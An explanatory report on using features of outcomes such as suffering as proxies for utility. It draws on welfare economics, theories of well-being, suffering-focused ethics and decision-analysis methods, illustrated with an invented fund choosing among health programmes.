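# Using Features of Outcomes, Such as Suffering, as Stand-ins for Utility

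## Why features of outcomes are used in place of utility

People working in ethics, welfare economics and decision analysis often rank outcomes by a few of their features instead of by their utility. An outcome here means a complete way things could turn out, including everyone's life in it. Its utility is, roughly, a number for how good it is or how much somebody prefers it. Nobody knows the utility of every outcome, so health services, charities and governments can't choose just by comparing utilities. They instead use features they can observe, such as days of severe pain or years of life. Suffering is a common choice, on the assumption that the more suffering an outcome contains, the lower its utility.

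### What a utility function would be, and why nobody has one

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome. In *Lessons from economics*, the philosopher John Broome gives the definition economists use, which is that A has greater utility than B, or u(A) > u(B), if and only if the person prefers A to B. Under this definition, the numbers represent only the order of the person's preferences, so 1, 2, 3 would work as well as 1, 10, 500.

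Choices between gambles give the numbers more content. Suppose a woman prefers A to B and B to C, and finds B for certain exactly as attractive as a gamble with an 80 percent chance of A and a 20 percent chance of C. If u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, then u(B) must be 0.8. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that if a person's preferences between gambles obey certain axioms, there is a utility function u such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, meaning the average of the utilities of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so au + b would serve equally well for any positive a. Ratios of differences stay the same under these changes, so the step from C up to B is always four times the step from B up to A.

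To write down a utility function for real outcomes, a person would first have to describe them. Twenty yes-or-no facts are enough to distinguish 2^20, or 1,048,576, outcomes, and the lives of a whole population involve vastly more than twenty facts. She cannot safely leave out the small ones either. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen about a polite dinner guest who never takes the biggest slice of cake. She may take the medium slice when there are three, but not when the big slice has gone, because the medium one is then the biggest. No single ranking of slices fits both verdicts, so a description of the outcome has to include what else was on the plate. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, discussing Dietrich and List's work, concludes more generally that the alternatives must specify everything that matters to the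 agent. Each added fact multiplies the number of outcomes. Descriptions can also include too much context. Dietrich and List point out that if no option ever occurs twice, some ranking will trivially fit any pattern of verdicts, and such a ranking doesn't help with the next case.

Even with a manageable list, people may have no preference between some of the items. A person's preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, she either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) describes a consumer who responds to several "dimensions" of an outcome but has no preference, not even a weak one, over certain trades of apples for oranges. This differs from indifference. Someone exactly indifferent between a year of blindness and a month of severe pain would prefer the pain if it were one day shorter, whereas someone who can't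 compare the two would still have no preference.

How common incomplete preferences appear to be depends on how researchers measure them. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) offered people monetary gambles. About 40 percent expressed incomplete preferences, though not often, and as many as 98 percent showed indirect signs of them. In the experiments of *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), about half the subjects made choices that fit incomplete preferences and that models with complete preferences rule out. Choice mistakes could not explain the pattern.

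Other studies test whether any utility function could have produced people's choices. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which 154 subjects repeatedly divided a budget among three assets at varying prices. Only 20 chose exactly as if they were maximising some utility function, and none exactly as if maximising expected utility, but more than two-thirds came close, losing less than a tenth of their budget through inconsistent choices. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, found more encouraging results for everyday goods. He showed 138 people 50 menus made up from six pairs of gift cards, and the choices of 100 of them came reasonably close to maximising a utility function. Even so, he would have had to discard about 22 percent of the average subject's choices to make the rest fit perfectly.

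Researchers can approximate a utility function for one person who chooses among six familiar items over 50 rounds. The conditions are very different when someone has to decide between blindness, pain and early death on behalf of strangers.

Utility is also hard to compare between people. An observer sees only their choices, which leave the unit of each person's scale arbitrary. Multiplying Ben's utility function by 100 doesn't change the preferences it describes, but it makes his utility dominate any sum of his and Anna's. Some economists hoped to find a common scale in "extended preferences", which are preferences between being one person, with that person's tastes, and being another, with theirs. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argues that this hope mistakes something that causes a preference for something the preference is about. *Hedonistic vs.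 Preference Utilitarianism*, an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives the example of a billionaire who walks past a homeless girl in the cold. If he bought her a coat, she would gain and he would lose a little money. A strict economist, who counts a change as an improvement only when the winners could at least compensate the losers, can't call this an improvement. Saying that the coat does her more good than the money did him requires a value judgement.

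Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, disagree with part of this pessimism. In their view, pleasure and pain are about as measurable as felt temperature, with a neutral point ("neither pleasant nor unpleasant") distinctive enough to support comparisons between people. But they propose to measure how life feels, which is different from what the gambles reveal.

### Three senses of "utility"

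Preference utility is a number that represents how strongly someone prefers an outcome, as shown by their choices, including choices between gambles. Experienced utility is how good or bad life feels from moment to moment, added up over time. Overall value is how good an outcome is, all things considered.

Kahneman and colleagues distinguish preference utility (which they call "decision utility") from experienced utility with a story about a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally and the other gives him a painful shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. The toasters have equal preference utility for him but different experienced utility. People with good memories can also prefer things that don't maximize their experienced utility, sometimes on purpose. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay mentions a monk who fasts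 for two weeks in pursuit of a higher calling, and people who would refuse to enter a machine that gave them blissful experiences.

Overall value can differ both from what people prefer and from experienced utility. In *Ethics out of Economics*, Broome (1999) imagines a flood that is certain to ruin the farmers on one side of a river and enrich those on the other. Engineering works, funded by a tax, could prevent the flood and leave everyone modestly prosperous. But each farmer optimistically thinks the flood will probably ruin the other side, so they all prefer not to build the works. Broome stipulates that the ruin would be bad enough to make building the works the better option, so the farmers unanimously prefer the worse one. He thinks the government should perhaps respect their preference anyway, but that is a separate question from which option is better. Overall value can also differ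 from total experienced utility. Two people whose lives feel like 8 and 2 have the same total as two whose lives feel like 5 and 5, but anyone who cares about equality will not consider the two outcomes equally good.

In *Utility*, Broome (1991) describes how the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham narrowed the word "utility" from usefulness in general to usefulness in producing happiness or preventing pain and unhappiness, which Bentham thought came to the same thing. Nineteenth-century economists kept utility tied to pleasure and pain. Their successors gradually dropped the connection, and Kahneman and colleagues give the two standard justifications: nobody can observe another person's experience, and nobody needs to, since rational people who want to feel good will choose what makes them feel good. By 1932 the economist Lionel Robbins was denying that anyone could compare different people's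 happiness at all. Von Neumann and Morgenstern then gave economists a numerical measure of utility again, this time based on choices between gambles, and some took the numbers for amounts of wellbeing.

That last step is a mistake unless a further assumption holds. Suppose, following an example of Broome's, that the amount of good in someone's day equals the number of hours she spends on philosophy. She can have one hour for certain, or toss a coin for two hours or none. Both options give the same amount of good on average, yet she may reasonably prefer the certain hour. If her preference utility is the square root of the hours, the certain hour scores 1 and the coin toss about 0.71. Her preference utility then combines her good with her dislike of risk. The economist Kenneth Arrow warned in 1951 that the scale drawn from gambles has no special ethical significance. Which sense of utility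 a person should want depends partly on a theory of well-being, and a fund that spends money on other people's lives will usually want overall value.

### Features, proxies and the correlation assumption

A feature, which decision analysts call an attribute, is one describable aspect of an outcome, such as days of severe pain or years of life. Features of some sort are hard to avoid in ethics, whatever one thinks about utility. Dietrich and List show that a very large class of moral theories can be written as two lists: the properties that matter in a given context, and which sets of properties outweigh which others. An ethically relevant feature is one on the first list.

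A feature becomes a proxy when someone measures it in place of the thing she cares about. How well it serves depends on how closely the two go together, and the usual gauge is correlation, a number between −1 and 1. It is 1 when two quantities rise together in a perfect straight line, −1 when one falls in a straight line as the other rises, and 0 when there is no straight-line relation. Kahneman and colleagues describe a study of patients who reported their discomfort every 60 seconds during a colonoscopy and afterwards rated the whole procedure. The average of the worst moment and the final moments correlated with the later rating at .67. The length of the procedure, which varied a great deal from patient to patient, correlated with it at .03. Length looks like an obvious proxy for how bad patients will say it was, and it was close to useless. (For the total discomfort they went through,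 as opposed to their verdict on it, length plainly matters. A proxy is good or bad only relative to a target.)

The correlation assumption for suffering is that outcomes with more suffering have lower utility, and that this correlation is close enough to rank outcomes by suffering. If the measure is the amount of suffering removed, the correlation is positive instead of negative, so a higher score indicates higher utility.

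From here on, this report uses an invented example in which a fund can pay for one of three programmes. Its staff have scored each programme from 0 to 10 on three features.

| Programme | Suffering removed | Abilities gained | Years of life gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain clinic | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Cataract surgery | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Vaccination | 4 | 2 | 9 |

Ranking the options by suffering alone puts the pain clinic first, vaccination second and surgery third. Ranking by abilities alone would put surgery first, and ranking by years of life alone would put vaccination first. Before the fund ranks by suffering, it needs to know what it is assuming, and people who say that suffering and utility go together may mean any of three claims.

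The weakest claim is that suffering is part of utility. If two outcomes are alike in every other respect, the one with less suffering has the higher utility. Bentham built this into his definition, and few people would deny that it holds for experienced utility or overall value. For the fund, the clinic's 9 therefore counts in its favour, but the claim doesn't determine how much it counts against nine points of extra life.

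A different claim is that suffering is evidence of utility: learning that an outcome contains less suffering should raise one's estimate of its utility. This can be true even if suffering is not part of utility. Someone who thinks that only preferences matter can still take suffering as a sign that people are not getting what they want. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, the writer guesses that about 90 percent of the time, his own selfish preferences agree with his interest in feeling good. The claim can also be false when suffering *is* part of utility. If utility is other goods minus suffering, a long life with 40 units of other goods and 10 of suffering scores 30, while a short life with 10 and 5 scores 5. The long life has more suffering but higher utility, because a longer life has room for more of everything.

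Ranking by suffering requires a third and much stronger claim, that listing outcomes from least suffering to most gives the same order as listing them from highest utility to lowest. Most of the ranking's appeal, however, comes from the weakest of the three claims. A single pair in the wrong order refutes the third claim, so it can be false even if suffering is good evidence about utility. If suffering and utility both followed bell curves and had a correlation of −.67, as strong as the link between the colonoscopy patients' pain at the worst and final moments and their ratings, the outcome with less suffering would have the higher utility in only about 73 percent of randomly drawn pairs. A donor who thinks that vaccination's eight-point lead in years of life outweighs the clinic's lead in the other two columns rejects the fund's order, but can still agree that pain is bad.

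Using suffering or any other proxy for utility therefore takes several steps, and their order matters. The fund's staff must first decide which sense of utility they mean and how suffering relates to it. They must then choose their features and decide whether to use suffering alone or in an additive score, a weighted sum of several features. They have to measure each feature and set its weight against the others. Next, they should test whether the proxy correlates with utility in cases where they can measure utility independently. Only then should they use the proxy to make decisions, and they should do so carefully, because a proxy that predicts utility well can still mislead people who use it to choose.

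## Deciding what utility means, and how suffering is related to it

The utility the fund's staff want is overall value, much of which depends on people's well-being, or how well their lives go for them. Philosophers disagree about what well-being consists of, and the correlation assumption means something different on each account.

### Three accounts of well-being

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit sorted theories of well-being into three kinds. Hedonists think the best life for someone is the happiest one. Preference theorists think it is the life that best fulfils the person's desires. List theorists think certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* describes this taxonomy as now standard, but argues against it.

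For a hedonist, utility is pleasure minus suffering, or u = P − S. An outcome with less suffering is therefore better unless its pleasure is lower by an even larger amount. How often that happens depends on how pleasure varies. The table shows how well a ranking by suffering would match a ranking by utility if pleasure and suffering both followed bell curves. In the first three rows, pleasure and suffering vary equally across outcomes.

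| How pleasure behaves | Correlation of suffering with utility | Pairs of outcomes in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Tends to fall as suffering rises (correlation −0.5) | −0.87 | 83% |
| Unrelated to suffering | −0.71 | 75% |
| Tends to rise with suffering (correlation 0.5) | −0.50 | 67% |
| Unrelated, but varies three times as much | −0.32 | 60% |

Even in the last row, suffering does better than a coin toss, which would get 50 percent of pairs right. But to find out which row describes the world, a hedonist has to measure pleasure as well as suffering, at least in a sample of cases.

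The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry describes a soul in heaven that can choose between eighty years of a very fulfilling human life and the life of a barely sentient oyster, which feels very low-level pleasure for as long as the soul likes. If Bentham was right that only the amount of pleasure and pain matters, the oyster's life must be better if it is long enough. Many people say they would choose the human life however long the oyster lived. Someone who ranked the two lives by suffering alone, leaving out pleasure, would prefer even a short-lived oyster, because an oyster that feels only mild pleasure suffers less than any human being.

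For a preference theorist, suffering is evidence about utility because people usually want it to stop, but the evidence is incomplete. If a man's business partner lies to him for forty years without being caught, the man never suffers from the lie, though his desire for an honest partner goes unfulfilled. Many preference theorists also count what people would want if they knew more, which an observer can't infer from how they feel now. Suffering can also accompany a fulfilled preference, as when a monk chooses to fast. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay describes a hypothetical pig whose one overriding desire is for torture, and which wants it more the longer the torture lasts. The writer thinks few real animals are like this. But since such a pig is conceivable, a preference theorist who uses suffering as a proxy is relying on a fact about the creatures we know that can't be deduced from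 the theory.

For a list theorist, suffering is one entry among several, and some lists leave it out. The psychologist Martin Seligman's list for positive psychology, for example, consists of positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Someone who uses suffering as a proxy for the whole list assumes that the other entries tend to be worse where suffering is worse. This is plausible when comparing rich and poor places, because poverty and disease bring pain, ignorance and early death together. It is less plausible when comparing programmes. Cataract surgery restores sight to people who may not be suffering much, which is why the fund's staff gave it 9 for abilities and only 3 for suffering.

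### What counts as suffering

So far, suffering has meant any experience that feels bad to the one who has it. Some writers define it more narrowly. The philosopher Michael Brady thinks that a person suffers when she has an unpleasant feeling and wants not to be having it. The physician Eric Cassell defined suffering as severe distress at a perceived threat to a person's integrity. In *How Much Does Suffering Matter?*, Kious (2025) finds "integrity" unclear and takes Cassell to mean distress at a threat to something the person cares about.

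A runner near the end of a marathon might welcome the burning in her legs as part of what she came for. She might also have a blister that doesn't worry her, though she would rather not have it. And she might be afraid that she has ruined her knee, and want that fear to go away.

| Definition of suffering | Burning legs | Blister | Fear for her knee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any bad feeling | Yes | Yes | Yes |
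| A bad feeling she wants to stop | No | Yes | Yes |
| Distress at a threat to something she cares about | No | No | Yes |

Suppose that she later counts this as the best day of her year. If suffering is any bad feeling, she suffered for hours on an excellent day, and her case is evidence against the correlation assumption. Brady's definition takes out the pain she welcomed and so strengthens the assumption. For a preference theorist, it even guarantees that each instance of suffering frustrates one preference, namely the desire for the feeling to stop. (It may not be her strongest preference. She also wants to finish the race.)

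Kious's reading of Cassell also excludes the runner's blister from suffering, because she suffers only when she thinks she may lose something she cares about. Whether this makes suffering a better stand-in for utility depends on the theory of well-being. It does if utility depends on her preferences, since suffering is now tied more closely to what she cares about. For a hedonist, suffering becomes a worse stand-in, because the blister lowers her utility by making her day feel worse but doesn't count as suffering.

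Some philosophers define suffering as a failure to flourish, whatever the person feels. By that definition, a runner with a small fracture she hasn't noticed is already suffering. If a list theorist adopts it, the correlation assumption becomes true by definition, and a better life can never contain more suffering than a worse one. But suffering is then of little use as a proxy, because the theorist has to work out how well a life is going before she can say how much suffering it contains.

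The narrower definitions based on feeling have difficulties too. *Pleasure and suffering are not conceptual opposites*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises one for Brady's definition. Someone who is afraid of a bear wants the bear to go away, but it isn't clear that she has a separate desire for her fear to go away. A newborn having surgery without anaesthetic is another difficult case, because she can't notice a threat to anything she values, and people dispute whether she can have desires about her own feelings. The fund's staff would do better to keep the broad definition, which covers the newborn and lets them find out whether suffering correlates with utility instead of settling it by definition. They will then have to treat welcome pain as a known exception.

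### Whether distress matters beyond its causes

Kious, a psychiatrist, disagrees with the many people who regard relieving suffering as the main purpose of medicine. He thinks doctors should instead treat the problems that cause suffering, because the distress itself adds little to the reasons for treating them. He argues this by comparing people who differ only in how distressed they are.

In one case, Sigmund and Aaron arrive at an emergency department with identical heart attacks, and the hospital has one catheter lab. Sigmund is extremely frightened, but Aaron, who has practised meditation for years, is not. Sigmund's fear will not affect his prognosis. Kious thinks the doctor should toss a coin, and that Aaron could reasonably complain if he lost his equal chance of treatment because he was less afraid. Kious reaches the same conclusion about two children facing a pit bull, one of whom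 is shaking and crying more than the other, and about two students with equally bad papers when the professor has only one C+ to give.

On Kious's indicator theory, distress alerts people to reasons they already have. If a woman's boss threatens to fire her, she has a strong reason to be more productive, and that reason is just as strong after her anxiety wears off, provided the threat remains. Kious argues that someone who counts both the job and the anxiety about it is counting one reason twice. Counting both would also favour whoever feels most, since a person who is distressed by her own distress, and then distressed by that, would seem to have an ever larger claim on everyone else.

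Kious gives distress some weight. In another of his cases, Sigmund secretly uses an ultrasonic device from across the street to stimulate Aaron's amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear, and fills him with terror. Nothing is threatening Aaron, so his terror indicates nothing, and Kious agrees that the attack is wrong mainly because of how it feels. But he thinks reasons based on how distress feels are weak, and that almost any other human interest outweighs them.

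The coin tosses don't establish that much. They are about who has a claim to treatment, and fairness can require equal chances even when one outcome would be slightly better. Aaron may die calmly if the doctor treats Sigmund, and Sigmund may die in terror if she treats Aaron. Someone can consistently think the second outcome is worse and still toss the coin. Kious accepts that if Sigmund's fear gives him any greater claim, this is because treatment might relieve it. That is enough reason for a fund that compares outcomes to count the fear.

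Another of Kious's cases seems to count against his view. Viktor and Irvin are soldiers who have each injured a little toe. Without immediate surgery, Viktor will lose five millimetres of his toe and is also likely to develop moderate long-term anxiety, while Irvin will lose ten millimetres of his. Neither toe injury will affect what they can do. Kious thinks Irvin clearly has the greater claim to surgery. But hardly anyone would accept years of anxiety to save a few useless millimetres of toe, and Kious himself notes that people often give up other interests to avoid distress and that others consider this reasonable.

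His case about starvation is much stronger. Anna and Hans are both severely malnourished, but Anna is slightly worse off. Severe malnutrition causes apathy, so she no longer feels distress, while Hans still does. Anyone who handed out food according to distress would feed Hans first. However much distress matters in itself, the case shows that it can stop reflecting how badly off a person is just as their condition becomes most serious.

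Brady defends the view that suffering is a feeling, though he is arguing against philosophers who equate suffering with a failure to flourish, not against Kious's argument about weight. He points out that pain gets people to protect a damaged body more reliably than the mere belief that it is damaged, and that remorse is better than a cool judgement of guilt at getting wrongdoers to apologise. Such pain and remorse are part of functioning well. If suffering were the disruption of good functioning, they couldn't be suffering, and neither could a parent's grief for a dead child. All three plainly are suffering, so he concludes that the definition is wrong. His opponents can reply that pain disrupts one capacity to protect another, as when the pain of a sprained ankle stops someone walking so that the ankle can heal. That reply works less well for grief, which seems to be the right response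 to a death even when it protects nothing.

Brady's argument separates suffering from poor functioning, but it leaves open how much the feeling weighs against other interests, which Kious disputes. The two agree that people ought to feel some distress. Kious concludes this from the case of a patient who was taking antidepressants when his sister died and worried that the drugs would keep him from grieving properly. Brady goes further and thinks that fitting pain and remorse are good in themselves. If so, even the weakest link between suffering and utility needs a qualification, because an outcome in which a murderer feels no remorse contains less suffering than one in which he does, but may not be better.

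### Whether happiness can outweigh suffering

People with suffering-focused views think that reducing suffering has special or sole priority. The strictest of them think that nothing else counts, so that u = −S. For them, ranking outcomes by suffering is the same as ranking them by utility, so suffering isn't a proxy. Others count pleasure but give suffering extra weight, so that u = P − kS, with k greater than 1. The extra weight strengthens the correlation between suffering and utility. When pleasure and suffering are unrelated and vary equally, a ranking by suffering orders 75 percent of pairs of outcomes correctly if k is 1, 90 percent if k is 3 and 97 percent if k is 10. Still others think that some suffering is so severe that no amount of pleasure could outweigh it, although pleasure can outweigh milder suffering.

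The best case for these views is an argument against their opponents' assumption that enough good can always make up for something bad, at least within the same life. Ajantaival (2023), in *Minimalist views of wellbeing*, written for the Center for Reducing Suffering, calls this the offsetting premise. Anyone who accepts it must say that a life with long periods of unbearable agony, plus enough bliss at other times, goes better than a life with no troubles. Ajantaival thinks the premise's defenders have never properly justified it. Nearly everyone agrees that it is worth accepting a mild pain to avoid a severe one, as people do at the dentist, but this trades suffering for less suffering. Showing that bliss can cancel agony it does nothing to relieve takes a further argument. Ajantaival also suspects that people believe in a positive opposite of suffering partly because they mistake relief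 from boredom or discomfort for something good in itself.

He describes how each account of well-being can do without the premise. Under Lukas Gloor's "tranquilism", people are well off to the degree that they are free from cravings to change their present experience, so dreamless sleep is as good as any pleasure. The philosopher Christoph Fehige thinks that frustrated preferences are bad, but that creating and then satisfying a new preference does no good. A list theorist can count ignorance and lost autonomy as bad without treating knowledge and autonomy as gains above a neutral level. These views all reject offsetting, but they don't all make suffering the only thing that counts toward utility. For Fehige, suffering is still only a sign of frustrated preferences, and people may never learn that some of their preferences were frustrated.

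Classical utilitarians, who give happiness and suffering equal weight, can appeal to choices people make all the time. Parfit, quoted in Knutsson (2016), gives the example of enduring intense cold on a mountain summit to see a sublime view. In Parfit's sense, the pleasure is greater than the pain if the two experiences together give us reason to choose both over neither. The view did not relieve any distress the climber was in. Someone who denies that happiness can offset suffering could reply that the climber would have been restless at home. But they would have to say something similar about every hardship people choose for the sake of joy, and it is hard to see what could count as evidence against them.

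Extreme suffering is more difficult for the classical utilitarian. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay discusses people who would refuse even one second of torture in return for eternal bliss. Few people express the reverse attitude and offer to endure endless headaches and nausea for one second of bliss. Most would accept the second of torture, the writer thinks, but if it were bad enough they might change their minds while it lasted. A classical utilitarian can answer that torture is a bad position from which to judge, since the victim would give up almost anything to make it stop, including things he would be right to keep. The same goes for someone judging agony from a state of bliss. People's choices are therefore good evidence that happiness can outweigh the cold on a mountain, and much weaker evidence about agony, which hardly anyone chooses and nobody can fully imagine from outside.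 (Critics of the strictest view also object that it seems to recommend the painless destruction of all life.)

### Whether there are amounts to compare

The weight k in P − kS is meaningful only if happiness and suffering have a common unit. The philosopher Toby Ord has used this to object to giving suffering more weight, since neither happiness nor suffering has an obvious natural unit. Knutsson (2016), in an essay on how such views differ from traditional utilitarianism, replies that giving happiness and suffering equal weight requires a common unit just as much. Algebra supports his reply. Suppose a woman's utility function is P − 3S, and she then adopts a unit of suffering one third as large. The number for every amount of suffering triples, from S to S′ = 3S, so her function becomes P − S′. She now gives suffering equal weight instead of triple weight, although she still judges every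 case the same way.

If the size of the unit were a fact, one of her two descriptions would be correct, but Knutsson doubts that there is such a fact. One person might judge that a researcher's joy at making the discovery she has worked towards all her life is as large as the misery of a depressed man about to kill himself. Another might reply that the joy is nowhere near as large, and that only a heroin rush, or some happiness no human has felt, would match the misery. Both may know all the same facts about the researcher and the man. Knutsson thinks their disagreement is at least partly about values, and that each has already used those values in deciding how much happiness and suffering there is.

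To avoid this, the fund's staff would need happiness and suffering to be highly measurable. To say that a village contains more happiness than suffering, they would have to know, for example, that Ann's suffering is twice as large as the happiness of each of her three neighbours, so that the total is −2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 1. Knutsson reports that economics textbooks generally reject this kind of measurement. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed measuring pleasure by counting the smallest changes in it that a person can perceive. The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö has developed the idea and gives a unit of pleasure the same weight as a unit of displeasure. Knutsson objects that if Adam can distinguish twice as many steps of displeasure as Bob, he may just be better at telling them apart, rather than suffering twice as much. Tännsjö accepts that finer sensibility should count for more.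 A brain scanner wouldn't solve the problem, because somebody would first have to decide which brain states count as equal amounts of joy and misery.

Knutsson's doubt is convincing about comparisons between happiness and suffering, but in his own illustration, two people with opposed values still agree about which of six individuals is suffering most and which is happiest. Values can also be better or worse supported. Parfit agrees that calling a pleasure greater than a pain is a normative claim, and thinks such claims are often true, though very imprecise. The fund's staff can therefore often agree on a ranking of suffering without agreeing on how to weigh suffering against happiness. They need a weighting to find out how closely that ranking matches utility, and when they choose one, they should say that it expresses a value judgement.

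Even with an agreed rate, a hedonist may wonder whether pleasure and suffering lie on one scale. Kahneman and colleagues treat good and bad feelings like temperatures above and below a neutral point. The forum post *Pleasure and suffering are not conceptual opposites* argues that suffering is not the lower half of that scale. It says that the opposite of pleasure is unpleasantness, and that suffering is unpleasantness together with a desire that pulls at a person's attention. An unpleasant feeling that someone could easily ignore would be mild suffering at most. Pleasure doesn't seem to need this pull. The post cites research in which drugs that suppress the brain's dopamine system lowered people's ratings of how much they wanted a drug such as cocaine, but not their ratings of how pleasant it was. If this is right, suffering varies both in how unpleasant it is and in how strongly it pulls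 at the sufferer's attention, and people would have to choose a formula for combining the two.

The research concerns pleasure, though, and the post acknowledges that in physical pain the unpleasantness and the pull on attention may be inseparable. The argument also depends on a narrow definition of suffering, because if the word covers every bad feeling, suffering is the opposite of pleasure by definition.

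But opposites can occur together, and one can change without the other. The philosopher Fred Feldman describes a man who is pleased to be smelling the roses and, at the same time, displeased about a speeding ticket. If the police cancelled the ticket, he would suffer less but would not necessarily enjoy the roses more. The fund could face a more serious version of this problem if the pain clinic prescribed a drug that removed most of a patient's pain but also dulled her enjoyment of food, music and company. Her score for suffering would improve, and the staff would not notice what she had lost unless they also asked her about pleasure.

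## Choosing which features to count

The fund's staff need a list of everything about an outcome that matters to their decision, so that they don't miss losses like the patient's dulled enjoyment. Decision analysts have a standard procedure for making such a list, in which people decide what they want to achieve before they look at what they can measure.

### Objectives first, then features

In *Problem Structuring for Multicriteria Decision Analysis Interventions* (Franco and Montibeller, 2010), decision makers first write down their objectives and arrange them in a "value tree", which breaks one overall objective down into more specific ones. For each objective at the end of a branch, they choose a feature, or attribute, that shows how far an option achieves it. Once they have also listed the options, they weigh the attributes against each other and score each option. A client choosing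 a site for an industrial plant in Brazil, for example, split "best plant location" into the logistic costs and the benefits of each site, and split the benefits into items such as the availability of skilled labour. Decision makers often return to earlier steps, since scoring the options may show that the tree needs changing.

The fund's staff could start with the objective of making people's lives go better and split it into less suffering, greater abilities and longer lives. They could also start from their three programmes and ask how they differ. Franco and Montibeller cite research showing that the two approaches can produce trees of different shapes. Starting from the programmes seems riskier for the fund. Someone comparing a pain clinic, cataract surgery and vaccination will quickly think of pain, sight and survival, but may never think of loneliness, because none of the three programmes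 does much about it. A programme to reduce loneliness would then score close to zero if someone proposed it later.

*Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) distinguishes means objectives, which matter only because they help to achieve others, from fundamental objectives, which people want for their own sake. Knowledge is a means objective for a student who wants it only to earn a higher salary, but a fundamental one for a student who enjoys knowing things. Analysts generally evaluate options by the fundamental objectives, so the fund's list depends on the theory of well-being its staff accept. A list theorist may consider being able to see good in itself, while a hedonist considers it a means to pleasure and less suffering and would list it only as a proxy for them.

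If the list includes both a means objective and the end it serves, the score counts one benefit twice. Suppose the staff gave the pain clinic 3 points for abilities because patients in less pain can walk further. The 3 points represent a separate benefit if the staff value walking for itself. But if they value it only because being stuck at home makes people miserable, they have already counted that benefit under suffering. Kious similarly objected to counting both a woman's threatened job and her anxiety about it.

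### Five tests for a feature

Once the staff have their objectives, they need something to measure for each. Keeney and Gregory (2005), in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, think people usually give this step too little thought. They distinguish natural, constructed and proxy attributes, which Franco and Montibeller illustrate with the Brazilian plant. A natural attribute is in general use and everyone interprets it the same way, such as dollars for logistic costs. A constructed attribute is a scale made for a particular decision. For skilled labour, the analysts wrote a set of descriptions ranging from wide availability in the region to having to train every new employee. A proxy attribute measures the objective indirectly. The client was concerned about getting planning permission, and the analysts measured this by how many months the application would take.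 Franco and Montibeller generally recommend direct attributes over proxies, and natural attributes over constructed ones where a clear natural one exists.

"Days of severe pain" can combine all three kinds of feature. Days are a natural unit, but "severe" needs a constructed scale, such as the patient's own rating out of 10. It measures severe pain directly, but if the objective is to reduce suffering, it is a proxy, because people also suffer from fear, grief and nausea. Keeney and Gregory's five tests help identify what to improve in the measure.

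| Test | What the test requires | How "days of severe pain" does |
|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | A clear relation between what happens and the level recorded | Fails until someone defines "severe" and says whether one bad hour makes a bad day |
| Comprehensive | Levels that cover the full range of possible consequences | Fails, because it leaves out moderate pain and all suffering other than pain |
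| Direct | Levels that describe the consequence itself | Passes for severe pain, but not for suffering as a whole |
| Operational | Information people can get in practice and can use to make trade-offs | Passes for adults who can report their pain, but not for newborns |
| Understandable | Levels that everyone involved can grasp and explain to others | Passes easily |

The second failure could change a decision. Suppose the staff count a day as severe if the patient rates her worst pain at 7 or more. On each of 30 days, one treatment lowers a patient's worst pain from 7 to 6, and another treatment lowers a second patient's from 10 to 7. By the staff's count, the first treatment removes all 30 days of severe pain and the second removes none, even though the second patient's rating fell three times as far. The staff could capture this difference by recording the number of days at each level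 from 0 to 10. That feature would be more comprehensive but harder to use, because they would have to collect more data and decide how many days at 5 are as bad as one day at 10.

Bell, Keeney and Raiffa (1977), in *Conflicting Objectives in Decisions*, list pain and suffering among the "intangibles" that are hard to measure, and warn that ignoring them might seriously distort an analysis. Analysts may nonetheless be tempted to replace such features with ones that are easier to count. Measurement problems are still common in health care. *Multi-criteria decision analysis for health technology assessment*, a review of methods for deciding which treatments to fund, found twenty studies that mention difficulties with choosing criteria or constructing attributes.

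Proxies are also difficult to use because someone has to judge how much a given level of the proxy is worth. Suppose the fund can't follow its patients home, so it counts courses of pain treatment instead of days of pain. A course prevents ten days of severe pain with probability 0.6 and otherwise does nothing. If every day of pain is equally bad, a course is worth as much as preventing six days of severe pain. In general, the utility of a level of a proxy is the expected utility of the target given that level.

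People may not do this calculation. *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* (Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues, 1987) discusses three shortcuts, which it calls the best guess, worst case and relative importance heuristics. In the fund's case, someone using the best guess would value a course of treatment at ten days, the likeliest result, and someone using the worst case would value it at nothing. A third person might ask how important pain is compared with blindness and give courses of treatment that same weight. She would overvalue each course by two-thirds because she forgot that 40 percent of them fail. All three could agree about how bad pain is and still make different decisions.

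### How much people leave off their lists

The five tests apply only to features someone has thought of. In three studies of business students, Bond and colleagues tested how well people can list their own objectives. They began with 84 MBA students from eight universities on the American East Coast, 62 of whom completed the task correctly. They asked the students to write down every objective relevant to choosing an MBA programme, a choice they had all made recently. The students then ticked the relevant items on a master list of 28 objectives and marked which of these matched something they had already written.

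On average, the students ticked 13.6 objectives on the list but had thought of only 6.0 of them before seeing it. When they ranked their ten most important objectives, 71 percent found that they had missed at least one of their top five, and 10 percent had missed the most important one.

Students might have ranked their own ideas highly out of pride, so the second study added a delay. The researchers asked 102 executive MBA students to circle their ten most important objectives. They emailed the students a week later to ask for a ranking, when the students were less likely to remember which objectives they had thought of themselves. Seventy students gave usable answers. This time 35 percent had failed to think of their most important objective. In the top ten, the average rank was 5.1 for objectives the students had produced and 5.8 for those they had only recognised.

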